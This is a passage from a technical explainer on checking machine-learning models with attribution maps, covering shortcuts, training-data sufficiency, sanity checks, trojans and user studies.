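The test shows that the model responds to the signal, but whether the response is a defect depends on the task. A suppressor variable would also change the output, for instance, but using one may be legitimate. The inspector can find out whether the training data caused the problem by counting how often the signal occurs in each class. A watermark on a fifth of the horse images and almost no others is a fault in the data, regardless of the model. The remedy is to remove the watermark or add it equally to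 all classes, retrain the model and repeat the test.

Finding a shortcut that nobody has identified yet requires a broader search. Researchers can hide the part of each image that ought to matter and train a model on the rest. If a model that sees only backgrounds still predicts the labels well on held-back images, the data contains a potential shortcut. They can also test the model on data from a different source, where the shortcut is unlikely to be present. The newsgroup classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 57.3 per cent in such a test, a clear sign of trouble before anyone had looked at an explanation.

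## Checking whether there is enough training data

Training data can have correct labels and no shortcuts and still be insufficient. There may be too few examples, or the examples may leave out cases that come up when the model is used.

Both depend on the intended use and on how much error the user can tolerate. Suppose the rent model, trained on flats within 5 km of the centre, has to predict rents across the whole region with an average error below 100 euros. For a four-room flat 10 km out, the formula gives 12 − 20 + 5 = −3, a rent of minus 300 euros. Adding another 100,000 flats from within 5 km would make the coefficients more precise, but this prediction would stay about as wrong. The existing data might be enough to predict rents near the centre.

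Attribution scores can make poor coverage harder to notice. *Random forest models of the retention constants in the thin layer chromatography* (2011) points out that if a training set has too few molecules of a certain class, a model may give a low rank to the variables that best describe that class. An inspector who read that ranking would conclude that these variables hardly matter.

### The sampling error behind a map

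Because attribution formulas hold the model's weights fixed, a map cannot show how much those weights would have changed with a different sample.

Linear regression shows how large that change can be. Suppose the target is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and both features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.9. With *n* examples, the standard error of each estimated coefficient, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is about

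$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}}$$

This gives standard errors of 0.23 for 100 examples and 0.023 for 10,000. At the input (1, 1), with the average input (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients return the two coefficients, so the scores have the same standard errors as the coefficients.

| Standard error of | 100 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Each score at (1, 1) | 0.23 | 0.023 |
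| Difference between the two scores | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Prediction at (1, −1) | 0.45 | 0.045 |

Either dataset could produce a map with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. If those are also the true coefficients, a model trained on 100 examples will put the features in the wrong order about a third of the time. With 10,000 examples, this will happen about four times in a million.

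The prediction at (1, 1) is more precise than either score because when one coefficient is too high, the other is usually too low, and the errors mostly cancel. A hundred examples may therefore be enough to predict the target but too few to tell which feature matters more. At (1, −1), the errors add up instead. Such inputs are rare when the features are so strongly correlated, so the problem is partly that the training data contains few examples like them.

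Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *RoSHAP*, using a dataset for classifying cancers by gene activity. Models trained on three different splits of the data all had perfect test scores, but their three highest-ranked genes differed. The data is therefore insufficient for choosing genes for expensive laboratory tests. It might be enough for classifying patients, although a perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of that.

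### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without new data. The analyst draws *n* examples at random with replacement from the training set, refits the model and recomputes the scores, then repeats this many times. In the regression example, the scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.23 for 100 examples and 0.023 for 10,000.

Refitting can also reveal features that a single model misses. Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative. SHAP applied to a single model gave four of the ten, including the strongest, a score of zero or nearly zero. Over 1,000 refits, the strongest feature ranked first and never scored zero.

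Analysts often report the average score over *k* refits, and it is easy to overstate the precision of that average. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, estimate its variance as

$$\left(\frac{1}{k} + c\right)s^2$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores across refits. Setting *c* to 0 would be right if every refit used fresh data. With resampled data, it would let an analyst shrink the estimated variance towards zero just by refitting more often. The usual correction sets *c* to the number of test examples divided by the number of training examples. For 15 refits that each train on 80 per cent of the data and test on the rest, the correction makes the interval 2.2 times as wide. It rests on strong assumptions, but in the simulations the uncorrected intervals generally missed the intended value far too often.

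Filling in missing values can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Golchian and Wright deleted 40 per cent of the values in a dataset of 1,599 wines and replaced each with the average for its feature. The model's mean squared error rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the top feature, fell drastically. When they instead filled the gaps many times with different plausible values and pooled the results, the error was 0.42 and the intervals reflected the uncertainty more accurately.

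Some published error bars leave out sampling error in the training data. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) keeps the model fixed and varies the order in which features enter the calculation. *φ-Table* (2025) also keeps the model fixed, and its intervals narrow as the analyst explains more rows, so they could be very narrow even for a model trained on 50 examples. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) plots pupils' expected maths grades against their Portuguese grades, compares intervals with and without the uncertainty from fitting the model, and finds that most of the uncertainty comes from fitting.

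In neural networks, random starting weights add further variation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to separate this variation from sampling error by training several networks with different seeds on each of several bootstrap samples. Ten seeds and ten samples require 100 training runs, which is infeasible for the largest models.

### Attributions as the training set grows

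Few studies have tracked how attributions change with sample size. The most direct evidence comes from Buckmann and Hill (2024), in *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*. They trained a simple classifier to judge the sentiment of financial news, using a small language model's internal representation of each sentence. To score a word, they deleted it and measured how far the sentence's representation moved relative to the classifier's decision boundary.

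They compared the scores from models trained on small samples with the average scores from models trained on 200 sentences. They split the difference into two parts:

- The spread is the difference between one model's scores and the average for models trained on the same number of sentences.
- The shift is the difference between that average and the average at 200 sentences.

With 30 training sentences, the spread was small compared with the scores of the important words, and the shift was about a third of the spread. Refitting at one sample size shows only the spread, so an analyst needs to refit at several sizes to see the shift. Even then, an error that remains at 200 sentences cancels out of the comparison.

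*Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) increased a sample of census data from 1,000 to 32,000 in six steps. Two kinds of explanation tended to agree more as the sample grew, but the agreement varied too much for the study to conclude that more data makes explanations more alike.

Researchers have also used variation in attributions across models to find features that the training data covers poorly. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Bley and colleagues, who computed attributions for every member of an ensemble, a set of models that make predictions for the same inputs. The features whose scores vary most across the members contribute most to the uncertainty of the prediction. After Bley and colleagues identified underrepresented features this way, retraining on a fuller dataset reduced the uncertainty.

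This method is promising because it can suggest what kind of data to collect, but correlated features can make its results misleading. In the regression with 100 examples, the variances of the two scores at (1, 1) add up to 0.105, while the variance of the prediction is 0.0105. The difference comes from the covariance between the scores, which Schiller and colleagues leave out when they use the method. To save computation, they also create their ensembles by randomly disabling parts of one trained network, so the variation they measure does not come from refitting on new samples.

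### Stable scores from insufficient data

Some medical studies treat stable attributions as evidence of a reliable model. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* drew 100 bootstrap samples from 165 training cases. It counted a feature as stable if it was among the top ten in at least 90 per cent of the samples and its attribution had the same direction in at least 85 per cent and varied in size by less than 30 per cent. The top five features all met these criteria. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a few patients, but it doesn't show that 165 cases are enough.

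A model can learn a shortcut as consistently as a real signal. If 200 of 1,000 horse images have a watermark, nearly every bootstrap sample will contain between 160 and 240 of them, and the model can learn the watermark every time. More images from the same source would make the attribution maps even more consistent. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) relies on this consistency to locate shortcuts. Most of its scores, which are derived from attribution maps, remained highly stable when the networks were retrained from different seeds. Errors caused by gaps in coverage can be just as stable. Every refit of the rent model on flats near the centre would predict roughly the same negative rent at 10 km.

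An engineer can also make scores more stable without adding data. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, and a suitable penalty in the regression example would halve both the expected difference between the scores and its standard error, from 0.45 to 0.22. Buckmann and Hill used a penalty and reduced the language model's 4,096 dimensions to ten, which probably explains some of the stability they found. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) compared maps of the same image from networks trained with and without that image. The maps were more alike for networks whose output can never change by more than their input does, and these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

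Unstable scores don't prove that the data is insufficient either. In the chromatography study, the selected variables differed greatly between samples, but the classification results hardly changed. One would expect this from strongly correlated features, because their ranking can depend on the training run.

A model's overall feature ranking can also be stable when its explanations of individual predictions are not. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) reports that, in a model predicting students' answers, the top feature's average importance was 0.594, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 over fifteen runs. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that the explanation for any one student is stable.

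### Learning curves

A learning curve directly measures whether more data of the same kind would help. The engineer trains the model on increasingly large random subsets, tests each version on the same held-out examples and plots the error against the number of training examples. Repeating this with different subsets and averaging the errors reduces the effect of which examples happened to be chosen.

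Buckmann and Hill did this for 17 text classification tasks. The average accuracy was 69 per cent with 10 training examples, 75 with 30, 80 with 100, 82 with 250 and 83 with 400. The corresponding error rates fit the curve

$$0.15 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to within one percentage point. On this curve, an error rate of 16 per cent would require 2,500 examples. But a curve that falls slightly more slowly towards a limit of 14 per cent fits about as well, and it would reach 16 per cent with fewer than 1,200. Learning curves are therefore more reliable for judging the next few hundred examples than for distant targets.

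A learning curve can flatten while the model's predictions are still too poor to be useful, so a plateau alone doesn't show that there was enough data. *Machine learning-based prediction model for the efficacy and safety of statins* treats a plateau as a sign that its sample was adequate. *Racing to the Starting Line* (2025) tried to predict improvement in cross-country runners, and its best model for men explained 2.3 per cent of the variance with a fifth of the training data and 4.4 per cent with all of it. The study reasonably concludes that modestly more data would not solve the problem, but notes that the curve doesn't rule out better predictions.

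In one of Buckmann and Hill's tasks, for example, which used texts about central banking, accuracy rose only from 62 to 63 per cent between 250 and 400 training examples. GPT-4 reached 67 per cent without training on any of the task's examples. Accuracy had nearly levelled off below what was achievable, so the limit probably lay in the model or its inputs.

### Held-out tests for each subgroup

An average error can hide poor results on a group with too little data, so the engineer should also measure errors separately for each group that matters. *Prediction of Tumor Shrinkage Pattern to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy* reports the AUC for each of three subtypes of breast cancer. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

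For hormone-receptor-positive, HER2-negative tumours, the AUC was 0.90 (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 0.94). For triple-negative tumours, it was 0.84 (0.70 to 0.98). If the requirement were an AUC of at least 0.8 for every subtype, the model would meet it for the first subtype, but the result for triple-negative tumours would be inconclusive. The first remedy for such a wide interval is to test more cases, which may show that the existing training data was sufficient.

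The number of test cases needed depends on the error target. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate in a group is below 5 per cent, an engineer needs at least 59 randomly chosen cases with no errors. Someone also has to decide which groups to test, perhaps using coverage rules based on an ontology. A held-out set drawn from the landlord association's records would contain no flats at 10 km, so a model could pass every test on it without being tested on such flats.

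### Uncertainty estimates

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and should shrink with more data. In the regression example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the sample size. The epistemic uncertainty is the standard error of the prediction, which is more than four times as large at (1, −1) as at (1, 1). Estimating epistemic uncertainty for every input would show where to collect more data.

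For neural networks, engineers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among models in an ensemble. This estimate should fall as training data increases, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates such estimates, reports that epistemic uncertainty fell with more training data on all six datasets for one version of its method and on five for another. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found no steady decrease for several leading methods, although it tested only small networks.

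*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that disagreement between ensemble members can depend on the training procedure rather than missing knowledge. In one setting, the variance within the ensemble is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale would quadruple the reported uncertainty with the same data. Shortcuts cause a different problem, because all members of an ensemble may learn the same one. In one experiment with handwritten digits, *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found that the uncertainty estimates looked much the same with and without a certain artificial shortcut.

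Before relying on such an estimate, an engineer can withhold part of the training data and check that the uncertainty rises. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) ran this check on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and its uncertainty estimate fell as the training set grew. Even when the estimate is low, the engineer still needs to test the predictions against real outcomes to establish that they are accurate enough.

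### Influence functions and data Shapley values

Data attribution can show which existing examples a model's performance depends on. Leave-one-out, which deletes one example at a time, can undervalue duplicates, and so can influence functions, which approximate it. If two flats in the rent data are duplicates, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero even if the information they share is valuable.

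Data Shapley values address this by averaging an example's contribution over training subsets of every size. If either of two duplicates would improve accuracy by 10 percentage points and adding the second would do nothing, each gets a value of 5. The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the $n$ examples, or $2^n$ models, so researchers use approximations. Zhang and colleagues explain that influence functions are also limited because they assume a convex training problem, which neural networks do not have.

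The average leave-one-out score is the gain from the last example, which is the slope at the end of the learning curve. The average data Shapley value is the total gain divided by the number of examples. If accuracy rises from 50 to 83 per cent with 400 examples, the average Shapley value is about 0.08 percentage points, whether the curve flattened after 100 examples or is still rising. A high average Shapley value therefore doesn't mean that more data would help.

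Data Shapley values are more useful for comparing groups of examples. If flats from one district have much higher scores than the rest, more flats from that district may be worth collecting. Influence functions can show which training examples a single prediction depends on. For the flat at 10 km, all of those examples would be within 5 km of the centre. An inspector who noticed this would have found the gap in coverage, but could have found it faster by comparing the flat's distance with the range of distances in the training data.

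## Checking whether training went right

The landlord association could choose a suitable architecture, collect good data and still end up with a bad rent model. The code might have matched rents to the wrong flats, a file of weights might have failed to load, or someone might have stopped the run too early. These faults affect predictions through the weights, so an attribution method can help find them only if its maps depend on the weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this dependence.

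### Random weights

The first test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after its weights have become random. The main version works from the top layer, the one nearest the output, to the bottom:

1. Compute a map for each test image with the trained network.
2. Replace the top layer's weights with random starting values and compute the maps again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, leaving the layers above it random, and continue to the bottom.
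4. At each stage, compare the new maps with the original ones.

For Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, this took 17 stages. Another version scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using SSIM and rank correlation, among other measures. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with both signed scores and absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

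The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed too.

In the integrated gradients maps, a bird's outline was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

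The formula accounts for this, since each score is an average slope multiplied by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white, the rest and the baseline are black, and two unrelated networks have slopes drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Both networks then give every black pixel a score of zero. Across the whole image, their signed scores have a correlation of 0, while their absolute scores have a correlation of about 0.58. A person looking at the two maps would see the same white shape in both.

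*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests without multiplying by the input. The integrated gradients maps for a network trained on random labels then kept almost none of the image's structure.

### Random labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. These labels had nothing to do with the images, so the network had to memorise them. The researchers then compared its attribution maps for test images with those of a network trained on the true labels.

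The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit. The integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign, and the researchers thought an analyst might mistake them for those of a properly trained network.

The analyst could find this fault without an attribution map by measuring accuracy on test images. The network trained on shuffled labels got about 10 per cent of them right, no better than guessing among ten digits.

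### Passing the tests

If a method's maps stay the same when the weights change, they can't reveal a fault in those weights. A method that fails is therefore ruled out for checking training, at least for the layers it ignores. Passing shows only that the maps respond to the weights. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

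Such a method is easy to invent. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print a square of static. Any change to the weights would produce completely different static, so the method would pass both tests, but an inspector could learn nothing from it.

The tests also compare a sound network with one the researchers damaged on purpose. An inspector looking for a training fault or a shortcut usually has no sound network to compare with.

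### Why some methods ignore the upper layers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* applied the weight test to a realistic fault, a bug that resets some layers to random starting values. The researchers reset the layers of VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, from the top down. Resetting the upper layers barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, several related methods and one common version of LRP. These methods all replace the gradient with their own rules for passing scores back through the network.

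*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why this happens with rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under such a rule, each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices tends to produce a matrix of rank 1, which turns any starting scores into a multiple of the same vector.

Suppose the upper layers pass down the scores (1, 0) if the class is "cat" and (0, 1) if it is "dog", and each of the three layers below multiplies them by

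$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores for "cat" become (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48) and finally (0.504, 0.496). The scores for "dog" end at (0.496, 0.504). After three layers, the two maps are nearly the same, so they hardly depend on what the upper layers passed down. If the lower-left entry were −0.4 instead, the two sets of scores would stay at right angles through any number of layers.

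Sixt and colleagues found this loss of information in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Of the modified-rule methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT had the problem too. The simplest LRP rule also avoids the problem, because in ordinary ReLU networks its scores equal the gradient times the input.

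Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. It discards negative values during the backward pass, and Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that its output partly reconstructs the input image.

People may not notice a fault from an attribution map, even if the map is sensitive to the upper layers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* asked 54 people to decide whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for sale. They saw its predictions along with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, all of which respond to the weights. The participants firmly rejected a network with a reset top layer because its predictions were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. The researchers note that people might rely on the maps more in a field where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

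### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the weight test because of the images used. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method depended on the weights.

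To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In the third, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In all three tasks, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one. In the third, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

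These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights, contrary to what the 2018 results had suggested. The evidence is a set of example maps, with no measured success rate. It also doesn't contradict the result about upper layers, because a fully random network differs from a trained one in its lower layers too. A method that depends only on the lower layers could pass Yona and Greenfeld's tests and still miss a reset top layer.

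Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Part of the SSIM formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. The noisiest method therefore gets the best score, and the gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to be noisy.

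Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should partly survive the scrambling. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it. Strongly active units in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose some units are at least five times as active as an equal number of others, and a unit with random weights adds up their outputs. If the total from the strong units is positive, the total from the weak ones exceeds it at most 6 per cent of the time. When they scrambled a single layer of ResNet-34, connections that skip layers preserved much of the output, so an unchanged map was partly correct.

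They recommend using the test only to decide whether scrambling has an effect, not to compare methods that pass. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the test, but the argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless. They also point out that Guided Backpropagation and LRP beat the gradient in tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of an image, but this is weaker support for these methods because such tests have their own problems.

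The result can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. On a scale they devised for judging changes in the maps by eye, all four methods scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0 and 5 for SSD. For Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation scored only 1. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at ReLUs, but EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method works like the plain gradient there. The exact scores mean little because the test used only 15 images and a subjective scale, but the missing ReLUs show that a method's result on one architecture may not hold on another.

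### Tests on recent models

Researchers still use the weight test, and results from 2026 confirm that the choice of measure matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied it to a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The table compares maps for 28 images before and after full randomisation. A lower value means a bigger change in every column except the last, Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, where a higher value does.

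| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH (built into the model) | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM for patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
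| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

RISE responds to the weights more than any other method when measured by the overlap of the top patches, which would be about 0.10 for two unrelated rankings, but it barely responds when measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with only positive scores. For example, if two patches score 1.00 and 1.02 in one map and 1.02 and 1.00 in the other, the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 even though the order is reversed.

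*qZACH-ViT* describes integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but the table supports this for only two. Under the other two, rank correlation and overlap, integrated gradients have the second-highest similarity of the six methods.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports a better-designed comparison for a weather model similar to GraphCast, which forecasts by passing information around a network of points on the globe. The researchers created five random versions of the model and compared their maps with each other as well as with the trained model's. Comparing the random versions with each other shows how similar two maps can be for reasons other than training, such as the architecture and the input. With integrated gradients, the random versions' maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained model's. This held for a forecast of Hurricane Laura,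 for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors.

A perfect score is sometimes meaningless. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomised ResNet-50, after which the model's output no longer depended on the image regions that LIME and a version of SHAP use as features. Both methods therefore produced constant maps, which the study counted as having zero similarity to the originals. This convention is sensible, but it gave both methods the best possible score for a blank map.

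Small samples are common too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reset ten randomly chosen layers and compared the maps for 32 pet photographs, using a single random seed. These recent tests, like the original ones, evaluate attribution methods on networks that the researchers deliberately scrambled. They don't measure how often someone would recognise a badly trained network from its maps.

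### Different maps from equally good networks

Correctly trained networks can have different maps because training involves chance. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of three tabular and two image datasets. They varied the starting weights in one pool, the order of the training examples in another, and dropout, which disables random units during training, in a third. In a further pool, they varied all three. Among the networks with nearly the best accuracy, they compared the maps of pairs that predicted the same class for the same input.

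The networks often relied on different features despite making the same prediction. For the tables, varying the starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the top features. For the images, it mattered less which source of chance varied. When a pool had more near-optimal networks, their maps didn't necessarily agree less. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that models can agree in their predictions but have different SHAP scores. How much the scores differ depends on the data, as Caraker and colleagues found for correlated features.

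Some of the disagreement comes from the attribution software. Exact Shapley values usually take too long to compute, so SHAP estimates them from a random sample of background examples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the sampling seed separately in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, but resampling caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows.

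In one example, two runs of SHAP gave different explanations for the same model's rejection of the same loan. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest. An inspector who didn't know that both lists came from the same model might conclude that someone had changed it.

An inspector could allow for normal variation by training 19 networks with the correct code and different seeds. They would then measure how far each of the 20 maps, including the suspect network's, lies from the average of the other 19. If the suspect came from the same procedure, its map would be the farthest from the average only 5 per cent of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The miss rate would still be unknown, and a bug in the shared code would affect all 20 networks alike. The inspector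 could also compare the suspect's predictions directly with those of the other 19 networks, which would usually be more informative than comparing maps.

### Trojans

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone plants by tampering with a model's training data or weights. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular patch in an image, and then produces the output the attacker chose. Ordinary tests may therefore not reveal that training went wrong.

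Casper and colleagues (2023) used trojans as a benchmark for attribution. Because they had planted the triggers, they knew which pixels caused the wrong output. They took 16 methods from a standard software library and measured the average difference between each map and an ideal one, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception was a simple method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

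A map can do worse than a blank one on this measure and still show the trigger clearly. If the trigger covers 4 per cent of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that gives every trigger pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.05 has an error of 0.048. But a map with one bright pixel on the trigger and zeros elsewhere would beat the blank map, so the measure can also be lenient.

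The benchmark also gave the methods an advantage an inspector wouldn't have, because the images already contained the trigger. An image without the trigger has no trigger pixels to highlight. Attribution might therefore help explain a suspicious output after a trojan has activated, but it is poorly suited to finding the trojan beforehand. People can also train models to produce misleading attributions, as *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* notes.

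### Records, repeated runs and direct tests

More direct evidence of correct training comes from the training process, the files it produced and the model's performance.

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, which software can record at every step for both the training examples and a held-out set. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a ten-class classifier that starts with nearly equal probabilities should have an initial loss of about ln 10, or 2.30. A very different value suggests a mistake in the code or the starting weights. If the loss never falls, the weights may not be updating, and if it is still falling quickly at the end, the run may have been too short. If the labels were shuffled, the training loss would fall while the held-out loss stayed at 2.30 or rose. A normal loss curve doesn't prove that training was correct, because a network that learns a shortcut can have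 one too.

Engineers can test the training code on a problem with a known answer. For the rent model, they could generate artificial rents from the formula $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 5$ without noise and check that training recovers 3, −2 and 5. If the code matched rents to the wrong flats at random, both weights would come out near zero and the constant near the average rent. With the real data, a linear model trained on squared error has a single best solution as long as no feature duplicates another, and a separate program can compute it exactly for comparison. A neural network has no single correct set of weights, so the test on artificial data can only show that the code learns the kind of function that generated the data.

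The most thorough way to check whether a training run went as recorded is to repeat it. If the code, data, seed and hardware are the same, and the software performs every operation in a fixed order, the new weights should match the old ones bit for bit. But parallel processors often add numbers in a varying order, which affects rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Small rounding differences can grow during training, so the engineer may need to compare the held-out performance of several runs instead of their weights.

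Repeating the whole run may be too expensive for a large model. If the developer saved the weights at regular intervals, an inspector can instead repeat randomly chosen stretches of training between two saved points. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and someone interfered with 50 of them. Repeating 60 would include at least one altered stretch about 96 per cent of the time. If only one stretch was altered, the chance would be 6 per cent. Repeating the training also reproduces any bug in the original code, so the code needs its own tests.

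A reset layer is a simpler problem. When training ends, the software can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Computing the hash again before deployment and comparing the two reveals a damaged or substituted file. Comparing the weights in memory with those in the file reveals a layer that failed to load from an intact file, which the hash check would miss. The developer can also store a few inputs with their expected outputs and test the model on them whenever it starts.

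Testing a model on held-out data reveals serious faults whatever their cause. Suppose an image classifier with 1,000 classes should get 70 per cent of images right. An inspector tests it on 100 held-out images and rejects it if it gets fewer than five right. A network with a random top layer would get about one image in a thousand right, so it would pass less than once in ten million tests. A sound network would practically never fail.

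Detecting smaller faults requires a larger test and a good idea of what performance to expect. In the experiment with birds and dogs, for example, the wrong labels lowered the network's test accuracy by 6 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, the accuracies with and without the wrong labels would each have a standard error of about 1 percentage point or less, so the drop would be clear to anyone who knew the accuracy of a properly trained network. The drop alone wouldn't show whether the labels, the code or the weights were at fault, but the loss records and the repeated run could help narrow this down.

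All of these checks can miss a trojan that the attacker planted in the training data before the run began. The loss would fall normally, a repeated run would reproduce the trojan, the hashes would match, and the model would do well on held-out examples without the trigger. To find the trojan, the inspector has to examine the training data and records of where the data came from, or search for inputs that activate the trojan.

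## How people read attribution maps, and a test of shared meaning

An attribution map that reflects a defect is useful only if the inspector draws the right conclusion from it. In two studies of what people conclude from these maps, participants were asked to pass or reject image classifiers, some of which were defective.

### Fifty-four quality testers

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* recruited 54 people from a university mailing list to judge dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 per cent of them reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. After seeing the predictions and maps for four breeds at a time, they rated how willing they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

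The researchers used a sound network for ten breeds and four defective conditions. They reset the top layer, trained the network on random labels, and showed the sound network breeds it had never seen. For the fourth condition, they trained it on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for Chihuahuas. These are the median ratings for three of the five conditions, with the mean in brackets where the paper gives one:

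| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Background shortcut | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains an error, because the mean of whole-number ratings can't be below 1.5 if their median is 2. Swapping the SmoothGrad and integrated gradients medians with each other would resolve the contradiction. Participants clearly rejected the network either way.

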